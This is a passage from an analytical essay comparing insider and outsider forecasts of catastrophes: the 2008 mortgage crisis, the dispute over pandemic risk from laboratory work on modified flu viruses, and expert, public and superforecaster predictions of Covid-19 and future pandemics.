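| Scenario | House prices, per year | Probability | Predicted loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case and two rosier ones | Up 5% or more | 80% | 1–6% |
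| "Pessimistic" | Flat | 15% | 11.1% |
| "Meltdown" | Down 5% | 5% | 17.1% |

By 2012 the forecast loss on loans of that vintage was about 22%, because house prices had fallen further than in the meltdown scenario. Lehman's analysts had therefore understood quite well what a fall in prices would do to the loans. If they made a mistake, it was in giving the meltdown scenario a 5% probability.

One crash cannot prove that a 5% probability was too low, since events with a 5% probability do happen. Data that the analysts could have looked up at the time is better evidence that it was. American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation from 1890 to 2004, but the base case assumed growth of 5% a year before inflation. Analysts at JPMorgan stayed optimistic well into 2007, after prices had begun to fall.

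Even a 5% probability of a meltdown was far too high to justify the CDO ratings. Lehman's report predicted that a meltdown would cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated slices. The BBB slices inside a CDO would then have failed together, causing the CDO's own AAA slices to fail too. So the analysts' probability implied a risk of at least 5% for those AAA slices, about 26 times what Fitch's model allowed for an AAA bond.

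Hardly anyone seems to have compared the risk estimates for mortgage-backed securities with those for the collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) built from them. At the Swiss bank UBS, mortgage analysts reported that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB slices of mortgage-backed securities, while the bank issued and invested heavily in CDOs made of those slices. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), which drew on 87 interviews, found that organisationally separate groups evaluated the two products. Mortgage analysts modelled individual loans and could examine how a fall in house prices would affect each one. CDO analysts, who probably carried over habits from company bonds, estimated correlations from past market data, which included no nationwide fall in house prices.

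Foote and his co-authors cannot say whether the mortgage analysts kept quiet or their colleagues ignored them. The banks had put the analysis into reports and slide presentations, so tacit knowledge explains little here.

### What the managers did with their own homes

Traders would have earned bonuses by selling mortgage bonds whether or not they expected a crash, so their sales reveal little about their beliefs. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) instead examined what people in the business did with their own homes, where their own money was at stake.

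"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" drew its sample from the 1,760 people registered for the American Securitization Forum's early 2006 conference in Las Vegas, the industry's largest. The study selected names at random, added extra names from the firms most associated with the crisis, and excluded anyone who dealt in credit-card debt or other non-mortgage loans. It then searched for the rest in public property records. It went through 613 names to reach a sample of 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors.

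The researchers compared the managers with two groups of 400 people each. The first group was equity analysts who covered large listed companies other than homebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also did well in the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing. The second group was lawyers outside real-estate law, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

Managers who knew that a crash was coming should have sold homes in 2004–2006. If they were unsure of the timing, they should at least have avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. First-home purchases are less informative, because people tend to make them when their stage of life requires it. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners each year.

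| | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers sold homes less often than the equity analysts in every year of the boom, and bought them more often. In 2005 they made about 7 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after adjusting for age and for already owning several homes. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Their lead over the lawyers was about half as large and could be due to chance. The gap between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where the boom was much bigger than in New York, but that comparison includes only 52 people.

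Between 2000 and 2010, the managers, analysts and lawyers would all have done better if they had simply kept the homes they started with. Trading left the managers 3.8 percentage points behind that strategy, and the analysts and the lawyers each 2.0 points behind. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that bought them, the reverse of what one would expect if the sellers had known something the buyers did not.

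People also buy homes to live in, which complicates the test. The managers' average income at purchase was about $92,000 higher in the boom than before it, and someone with a large bonus may want a beach house regardless of where the market is heading. But a manager who expected the bonuses to stop should have spent cautiously relative to income. Instead, the managers' average ratio of purchase price to income rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4, much as the analysts' did, though the income figures come from mortgage applications and are noisy. Managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell homes bought during the boom in 2007 and 2008, especially after losing their jobs, which suggests that they had overestimated how long their high incomes would last.

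Other limitations are harder to resolve. The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere, although that was difficult and expensive for an individual. The sample included no chief executives, and an average over 400 people could hide a few dozen who knew of the danger. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are evidence of what they thought about house prices in general, not about the quality of the loans they sold.

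In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) measured returns from 2004 and found no significant difference between the managers and either comparison group. The finding that managers knew no more than other people is therefore firmer than the finding that they did worse. The draft also reported that lawyers who did specialise in real estate had done significantly better than the managers. That would be striking, because those lawyers knew the housing market but did not trade in it. The main text of the published article does not include these lawyers, so the result about them deserves less weight than the rest.

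### The case for bad incentives

The home purchases count against the claim that the typical manager foresaw the crash and hid it, but there is good evidence that incentives still did harm. In a study described in the 2012 draft, Keys and co-authors compared borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620, a cut-off that lenders used to decide which loans they could easily sell on. Borrowers just above the cut-off should have been very slightly safer, but their loans were 10–25% more likely to default, apparently because lenders checked them less carefully.

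Some insiders did have doubts. Coval and his co-authors quote emails that the US Securities and Exchange Commission found at a rating agency. One analyst complained that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Moody's, another large agency, earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating such products. In a 2005 song parody that surfaced in a lawsuit against Deutsche Bank, a trader urged colleagues to keep printing CDOs "even if the housing bubble looms" (Cheng, Raina and Xiong 2013, working-paper version).

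Emails that lawyers and regulators selected from millions cannot show how common such doubts were. Who lost money is better evidence, and on the whole it supports the view that people in the business were sincerely mistaken. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that had made subprime loans. Executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its hedge funds that collapsed in 2007. But the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman took large sums in pay out of their firms between 2000 and 2008. This left them less exposed to a crash, though they could have done it without expecting one.

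The two explanations can also work together. A lender who believes that house prices will keep rising has little reason to check a borrower's income, because the sale of the house would cover the loan. People who earn their living from a belief may examine it less closely. A manager's home purchases do not show whether the manager was simply mistaken or had been discouraged by pay from questioning the belief. Cheng, Raina and Xiong conclude, in a summary of the study for a general audience, that if Wall Street helped to relax lending standards, it did so without expecting a wider crash. If they are right, changing how bankers are paid would not have been enough to prevent the crisis.

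### Official economists and Rajan's warning

Economists at central banks and international institutions earned no fees from mortgage bonds, and most of them missed the danger too. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in March 2007 that the effect of subprime problems on the wider economy seemed likely to be contained. According to a commentary on VoxEU, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies for this kind of trouble, expected no repercussions for the financial system even after house prices had begun to drop. In the summer of 2008, IMF management was still confident that "the US has avoided a hard landing".

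The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which operates separately from management, reviewed this record three years later. Its *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011) describes the IMF's main message in 2004–2007 as overconfident. The full report, in a passage quoted by Tax Research UK (2011), blamed "a high degree of groupthink", intellectual capture, and a general assumption that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. It also faulted the IMF's models for concentrating on traditional macroeconomics and leaving out much of the financial system. The staff's reply, IMF (2011), pointed to reforms already under way, including compulsory stability assessments for the most important financial centres.

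Groupthink is easy to blame after a failure, but the same agreement would have looked like expertise if the group had been right. Still, the IMF's record weakens any explanation that relies only on bankers' bonuses.

In August 2005 the IMF's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, also warned central bankers at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that pay in modern finance rewarded managers for taking risks that earn steady profits and occasionally end in disaster. He thought this might have raised the probability of a catastrophic meltdown, though he called that probability small. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied that the basic premise of Rajan's paper was "largely misguided".

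Rajan warned about how banks and funds took risks, but he did not forecast a crash in American house prices. He was also an insider who ran the IMF's research department for most of the period in which the evaluators found the institution overconfident.

### Picking prophets afterwards

The best-known people to profit from the crash came from outside the mortgage business. John Paulson ran a hedge fund that specialised in company mergers, and he had never traded mortgages before he made $15 billion by betting against subprime bonds. Michael Burry, who had trained as a doctor, made almost $1 billion for his fund with a similar bet. One potential investor became less interested in Paulson partly because the leading mortgage specialists were far more optimistic than he was.

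Neither Burry nor Paulson had inside information. Burry read the prospectuses, and Paulson's team relied on a chart of house prices. After inflation, prices had risen 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7% a year over the next five years. The team concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to trend, although those two growth rates alone imply a fall of only about a quarter. The chart gave an outside view of housing, based on its long-run record, and an insider could have drawn it too. Both men were outsiders to the mortgage business but not to finance, and they made their living by looking for assets that other investors had mispriced.

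The profits of investors who bet against mortgage bonds are weaker evidence about probabilities than they seem. If insurance against a bond's default costs a total of 6 cents per dollar insured, it is worth buying for anyone who thinks the chance of default is above 6%. An investor could have made a fortune from the crash while thinking it unlikely, and while disagreeing with Lehman's analysts by only one or two percentage points. John Paulson did expect prices to fall, but others who placed the bet may not have.

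A bigger problem is how these cases were selected. After the crash, writers looked for people who had predicted it, not for fund managers who had bet on crashes that never came. Suppose that 1,000 people comment on the economy and that 10 of them can tell when a crash is due. Each of the other 990 has a 5% chance of announcing one in any given year, whatever the market is doing. In the year before a real crash, about 60 people will give a warning, and about 50 of them will just be lucky. Checking their records won't rule out all of the lucky ones, because about 30 of the 50 will have given no false alarm in the previous ten years. That leaves about 40 people with clean records, three-quarters of whom have no special insight.

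Hindsight also affects judgements about the insiders. The majority on the official US inquiry into the crisis wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". A dissenting minority answered that people can always find warning signs if they look for them, and that the signs are "most visible in hindsight".

A fair test must also count the warnings that failed. In 2010, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang ran such a test using the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economic forecasters, which records predictions whether or not they come true. The forecasters who were best at calling extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall, because they often made extreme predictions and most of those were wrong. Paulson and Burry may be exceptions, since they gave specific reasons in advance and the bonds failed for those reasons. But one correct call about 2008 is not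 enough to show that a person, or outsiders as a group, would be right about the next catastrophe.

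## Escapes of modified flu viruses: virologists against epidemiologists

No modified flu virus is known to have escaped from a laboratory and caused a pandemic, so nobody in this dispute can be singled out in hindsight for having predicted one. Both sides published their calculations. Two specialists in epidemics and biosecurity estimated that a laboratory working on such viruses would start a pandemic about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. A virologist who ran one of the laboratories replied that his would start one less than once in 33 billion years.

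### The ferret experiments and the two pauses

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets, the animals most often used to study human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had similar results. H5N1 has killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it does not spread well between people. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both papers and advised in December that the journals leave out the methods. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and then declared it over, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for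 Research Using Pathogens*.

The US government began the second pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories that year. *Gain-of-Function Research* lists accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. None of them happened during gain-of-function research, which means experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The government still stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals.

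### The two calculations

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and gave a rough version of the risk calculation they wanted the government to commission. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a centre for health security. They started from US reports on select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates. From 2004 to 2010, biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest of four levels, had four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, one infected worker has a 5–60% chance of setting off uncontrolled spread, which gives a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

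They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. Those figures imply between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The article prints 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower number looks like a slip, since the expected toll it gives, at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, fits 17 million.)

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) used the same reports and the same 5–60% range, but also multiplied by factors for the safeguards at his own laboratory, to which ten people had access.

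| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infections in one laboratory | 1 in 500 years | Fewer than 1 in 1 million years |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% |
| Interval between pandemics | About 1,000–10,000 years | 33–400 billion years |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million–1.6 billion | No figure, but he called theirs unrealistic |

### Where a factor of 40 million comes from

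The two estimates of the probability of a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. The next table breaks that factor into the steps that produce it and includes the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Fouchier's step | Cuts the risk by a factor of | His basis | Their objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the four was viral, so he used "less than one" | He kept the bacterial laboratories' years in the total |
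| Counts ten staff, not the average 34 | 3.4 | Ten people have access | Having access says little about hours worked |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | An assumption | Arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in the general population | The 0.2% already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drug after exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy | Overstated, and no use in an accident elsewhere |
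| Treated, vaccinated staff shed less virus | 100 | An assumption that he called conservative | 5 to 8 is more likely |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact at most, instead of about 100 | No data, and someone must detect the exposure first |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | It spread less well in ferrets than human flu does | It contradicts the reason for using ferrets |

The two reductions by a factor of 100 matter most. Without them, Fouchier's shortest interval would be 3.3 million years. He based the one for quarantine on an isolated worker meeting only a partner, or nobody, instead of the hundred or so people an adult ordinarily meets in five days. This calculation treats several days at home with a partner as no riskier than any other single contact. The other factor of 100 was for the drug and vaccine. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited clinical data suggesting that the drug cuts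 infectiousness about fivefold, and their best guess for a well-matched vaccine was a further 1.7-fold reduction.

The multiplication also overlooks that safeguards can fail together, as the diesel generators in the flooded basement did. Drug treatment, reduced shedding and quarantine together cut Fouchier's estimate of the risk 50,000-fold, but all three depend largely on somebody noticing the exposure. If staff miss 1 exposure in 100, the missed cases get little of this protection, and the combined reduction is closer to 100-fold. His 33 billion years then becomes about 66 million. Fouchier thought a missed exposure was unlikely, because staff and electronic alarms both monitor the equipment. However, in a review quoted by Lipsitch and Inglesby, most laboratory infections had no identified direct cause, which suggests that people often fail to notice when containment fails.

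Lipsitch and Inglesby also raised a more general problem, drawn from work by Toby Ord and colleagues. When a model gives an extremely low probability, the chance that the model is wrong may matter more than its result. Suppose there was only a one-in-a-million chance that their own lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000 per year, was right. That possibility alone would add a risk of 1 in 10 billion per year, about three times the highest risk in Fouchier's range.

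None of this shows that the risk was 1 in 10,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figure might be too high, including containment better than the level 3 standard and the possibility that a virus that spreads among ferrets would not spread among people. Sixty-six million years is still a very long interval, and it leaves the two sides about 80,000-fold apart. The starting rate of infection and the assumed factor of 10 account for a factor of about 140 in this gap. The other factor, almost 600, comes from staff vaccination, the adjustment for ferrets and the 100-fold reduction that remains despite the missed exposures.

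### Which infection record to start from

Much of the published argument was about the starting rate, although it contributes a factor of only about 14. Fouchier's treatment of the record was hard to defend because he divided one by the number of years observed. When a record contains no events, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is three divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 1 in 680, barely lower than the 1 in 500 he was trying to replace. The true limit would be higher still, because many of those laboratories did not work with viruses or were not level 3.

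Using infection records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases would have changed the result far more. Its Level 3 laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one per 100 full-time years, which is more than 600 times Fouchier's starting rate per person. Part of the difference arises because the institute counted hours worked, whereas the select-agent reports counted everyone with permission to enter. Fouchier also had a fair reason to prefer the newer select-agent reports, because safety practices had improved.

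Infection records probably miss cases, too. Few high-containment laboratories routinely test their staff's blood for signs of past infection, and a worker who gets flu may assume they caught it from a child or on a bus. On virology.ws, a virologist complains of the opposite error, because high-security laboratories must record even a computer crash as an incident. This is a good reason not to measure escapes by counting incidents, but Lipsitch and Inglesby counted infections.

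Fouchier also pointed to a decade of transmission studies without a recorded infection. Even if ten laboratories had done this work for all ten years, the general rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year would imply only 0.2 infections and an 82% chance of seeing none, so both sides would have expected this record.

### Knowing the facility

Fouchier's strongest argument was that general accident records describe other laboratories. His staff handled the viruses in airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when handling animals, and took antiviral drugs after any incident. Dutch and American inspectors both visited. Someone who has only read accident statistics can't judge how much these measures help. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that an assessment should take some account of the measures, and wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

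But Fouchier's knowledge of his own facility entered his calculation mostly as the factor of 10, for which he had no data. The two factors of 100 concern how much virus a treated patient sheds and how flu passes between people. Epidemiologists study those questions, and running a laboratory gives no special insight into them. Tacit knowledge may have justified a lower estimate than the general record gave, but it can't explain most of the 40 million.

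The case for using general records is that they include accidents nobody planned for. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly thought it was harmless or did not know that it contained H5N1. The sending laboratory's safeguards cannot protect people in the laboratory that receives the material, and an insider who lists one laboratory's protections may leave out this route of exposure.

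In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier answered that the CDC incidents had infected nobody, so he did not see how they affected his figures. He conceded that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the strains under study, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He added that security measures existed for that, but he could not describe them in detail, so outsiders had to trust him or the inspectors.

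Fouchier was replying to Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, who objected to judging one laboratory at a time. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years. At the general rate, the chance of at least one infection reaching the community was 45%. At Fouchier's rate it was 0.03%, but Klotz assumed a 10% chance that such an infection would start a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did, so the expected toll was still 4,200 deaths. Fouchier replied that only a little over a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safeguards, and that Klotz had given no reason for the 10%. With Fouchier's figure for spread, the expected toll is about one death or fewer. So even people who agree on how often workers get infected can disagree several thousandfold about the expected number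 of deaths.

Both sides had positions to defend. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field, with funding from the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and held a patent related to flu research. Lipsitch had already co-written an article calling for alternatives to the experiments. A change in how Fouchier described the virus fits the incentive explanation best. In 2011 he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 he doubted it would spread efficiently in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby knew of no new data that explained the change. They added that if ferret results are a poor guide to humans, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for predicting pandemics.

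### The commissioned assessment

NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently. The slides in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) describe an eight-month study designed mainly to compare modified viruses with natural ones. Gryphon interviewed only researchers about details such as how often laboratories ran experiments, because nobody else knew them. It concluded that a flu strain as transmissible as past pandemic strains, with a fatality rate of 5% or more, would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. It also found that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Fouchier and Inglesby sat on the panel that discussed the results.

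Gryphon's comparative design avoided the question that had divided virologists and epidemiologists, which was how large the absolute risk is. Gryphon did attempt an absolute estimate, which Klotz (2015) examined in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*. Gryphon knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, mostly studying seasonal flu. It calculated that if three infections had gone undetected, the 100 laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. For one laboratory, that is once every 75,000 to 500,000 years, which is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's range than to Fouchier's.

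But the figure of three infections was a guess, and most of these laboratories worked at level 2, with milder viruses and weaker containment. Klotz used Gryphon's own ratios to adjust the estimate for a stricter laboratory, which raised the interval to about 5.6 million years, though he thought that could be 50 times too long. Gryphon's independence removed the conflict of interest, but Gryphon wrote that there was very little data on human reliability in life science laboratories.

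### From the 2014 moratorium to the 2026 ban

The NSABB working group's draft, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), found that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and that some should not go ahead. It proposed an additional review before funding and suggested that the government consider collecting data on laboratory accidents. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the government lifted the moratorium in December 2017 and introduced a review framework for experiments that enhance potential pandemic pathogens.

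US policy has since become much stricter. In 2025 President Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A White House policy of July 2026, due to be implemented in mid-November, ends federal funding for such work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban covers seven categories, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for five years. About 40 projects suspended in 2025, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, remain on hold, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The policy does not yet cover privately funded research.

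Officials can ban categories of research without deciding whether to expect a pandemic in a thousand years or a billion, but someone must still judge which projects the ban covers. Researchers must first assess their own work, and a government board then reviews proposals that may fall under the ban. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the policy was so uncertain in practice that it could prove too loose or too strict.

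## Covid-19 and AI-assisted outbreaks: forecasts by specialists and others

The virologists and epidemiologists who argued over modified flu viruses never found out who was right. Covid-19 allows a better test, because thousands of people made numerical forecasts about it in early 2020 and the outcomes were known within a year. However, those forecasters were estimating the size of a disaster that had already begun, which is easier than estimating the probability of one that may never happen.

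### What experts and the public expected in April 2020

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared forecasts by 140 British experts with those of 2,086 members of the public. Nearly all the participants answered between 7 and 12 April 2020, two to three weeks into Britain's first lockdown. The researchers recruited the experts through social media, from occupations that journalists were then asking for predictions. The group included 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, but most were statisticians or mathematical modellers, and a statistician could qualify without having worked on infectious disease.

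Everyone answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of 2020 and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Some members of the public struggled with the instructions, so the main comparison used only the 524 who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. The table gives each group's median forecast and, in brackets, the share whose ranges contained the outcome.

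| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

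Only the number of deaths is an official count. The researchers calculated infections by dividing deaths by a later estimate of the British fatality rate, so an error in that estimate would affect both the fatality rate and the number of infections.

The experts' median was closest on every question, but the public did almost as well on deaths. The public's errors about infections and the fatality rate offset each other, so its forecast of deaths alone overstates how well it understood the epidemic. Its median for infections was 25 times too low, while its median for the British fatality rate was more than three times too high. The experts were nearly right about the fatality rate and about a third too low on infections.

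Recchia and his co-authors suggest that the experts did well on fatality rates because they had seen the early published estimates. Knowing those estimates was useful, but it wasn't tacit knowledge, since an expert could have passed them on in a sentence.

The experts also did better as a group than as individuals. A typical expert's forecast of infections was wrong by a factor of 3.2, but the group's median was wrong by a factor of only 1.6, because some experts guessed much too high and others much too low. The public's median was still far too low, because half of the public's answers were at least 25 times too low.

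### The central estimate and the width of the range

A good forecaster puts the central estimate near the truth and makes the range wide enough to allow for what they don't know. Someone who knew nothing about epidemics could allow for their ignorance by giving very wide ranges. If people had been perfectly calibrated, their 75% ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, the numerate public's 0.7 and the whole public's 0.5.

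These figures reflect both skills, because a range of a given width is more likely to contain the truth if its centre is close to it. The experts' medians were within a factor of about 2.5 on every question, but their ranges missed more than half the time. Their training had taught them much more about the disease than about how wrong their estimates could be. People seem to learn to judge their own error mainly from frequent feedback. Weather forecasters, who get it daily, are well calibrated, but an epidemiologist may see only one pandemic like Covid-19 in a career.

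This overconfidence matters for catastrophe probabilities because the worst outcomes lie at the edge of the range. An expert who expected 30,000 deaths and gave a range ending at 50,000 assigned little probability to the 75,000 that followed. The experts the public hears from may also be more overconfident than most. Recchia and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts on world politics who gave more interviews and advised more policymakers tended to be more overconfident.

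The survey has weaknesses. It asked people for a single number before their range, which tends to pull the range towards that number, and all four questions concerned one epidemic. A higher proportion of the experts than of the public were male, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the experts' advantage.

Experts sometimes overestimate epidemics. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, they and their models mostly predicted too many deaths. Four of seven "best case" forecasts were still higher than the final toll.

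### Disease modellers in the first months

Professional infectious disease modellers are insiders in a much stricter sense than the statisticians in the British survey. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 41 of them in 13 rounds between February and May 2020, with 15 to 22 answering each week. The researchers averaged the modellers' probabilities in an equally weighted linear pool.

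In mid-March, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 Covid deaths, the pool gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000. The recorded total at the end of the year was 336,802. In each of five surveys up to early May, the pool's median forecast for that total was too low, but its range contained the outcome.

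The modellers' forecasts of case numbers one week ahead followed a similar pattern. In the first four surveys, the pool's median was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, perhaps because the researchers had begun sending the modellers weekly feedback. All 13 of the pool's 90% ranges contained the eventual count. McAndrew and Reich suspected that the ranges were too wide, but 13 perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would all contain the count about a quarter of the time.

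Individual modellers' forecasts were less cautious than the pooled one. In a survey on 16 and 17 March, 18 modellers gave the minimum and maximum number of cases they expected by 29 March. According to Recchia and his co-authors, the actual count exceeded the maximums of 15 of the 18. Even the 80% range that the team published at the time ended at 81,500, far below the actual count of 139,061.

A linear pool is wide partly because its members disagree. If one modeller expects 10,000 to 20,000 cases and another expects 40,000 to 80,000, the average of their probabilities runs from 10,000 to 80,000, although neither was that uncertain. An official who had consulted only one confident modeller would have missed this disagreement. Giving more weight to modellers with better records did not significantly improve the pool, because no modeller was consistently more accurate than the others.

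Pooling the modellers' estimates could not correct mistakes they shared. Their estimate that testing was finding 6–16% of infections agreed with the computer models of the time and may have come from them. Some later studies suggest the share could have been as low as 0.1%.

### Generalists on the same questions

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute, joined the surveys in the tenth round and later compared its users' forecasts with the modellers' on eight questions. Four questions asked for the probabilities of several possible outcomes. Metaculus scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Its users averaged 0.30 and the modellers 0.66. The other four asked for a number, and the users' median was off by 11% on average and the modellers' by 26%.

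The second comparison is weaker than it looks. The modellers were closer on two of its four questions, including the one about US deaths. Most of the gap came from a question about new cases in Georgia, and without it the average errors are 13% and 15%. The modellers had also given two answers for Georgia, where the actual figure was 659 cases a day. They forecast 1,044 if the state loosened its restrictions and 487 if it didn't. Metaculus used the 1,044, but McAndrew and Reich judged that events were closer to the second scenario.

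The generalists' lead on the probability questions is more convincing, because they did better on all four, but those questions covered only a few weeks of one spring, and Metaculus was scoring its own users' forecasts. In early May, both groups forecast US deaths by the end of the year, and the modellers' median of 256,000 was closer to the outcome than the users' 197,000. Both groups' 80% ranges contained the outcome, though the users' range was less than a third as wide.

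Superforecasters did worse on a question about how many cases the World Health Organization would report by 20 March 2020. On 20 February they gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000, according to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) shows that they had raised this only to 13% by 13 March. The count on 12 March was 125,288, so growth of 6% a day would have taken it past 200,000 by the deadline. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

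Law (2020), *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, presents the same forecast as a success. Law reports that in early February the superforecasters predicted between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, and that the world reached 200,000 only a day before the deadline. Both accounts are fair, because the central estimate was good for early February but the superforecasters gave too little probability to higher counts. One missed forecast can't show that they were badly calibrated in general.

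Tetlock told Law that experts had been good at warning of the basic danger, while talented amateurs were better at putting probabilities on events as the crisis developed. He had a commercial interest in saying so because he co-founded the company that employs the superforecasters, but the Metaculus results for the spring are mostly consistent with his claim.

By the summer of 2021 there was much more data, and specialists had less of an advantage. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to predict British cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Of the 90 entrants, 21 described themselves as experts. In two-week forecasts of cases, the experts' combined 90% range contained the outcome in 10 of 13 weeks, compared with 7 of 13 for the other entrants. For deaths, both groups' ranges contained the outcome in 10 of 13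 weeks, and which group scored better depended on the scoring method. The two groups together scored better than either did alone. People who enter a forecasting contest are not typical members of the public, which may also explain why the gap was smaller than in April 2020.

### Future pandemics in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament on existential risk asked about future pandemics. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams gives the median forecasts from the tournament's final survey of 73 superforecasters and seven specialists in biological risk.

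| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk specialists |
|---|---|---|
| A natural pathogen kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| An engineered pathogen does so | 0.8% | 3% |
| A natural pathogen causes human extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
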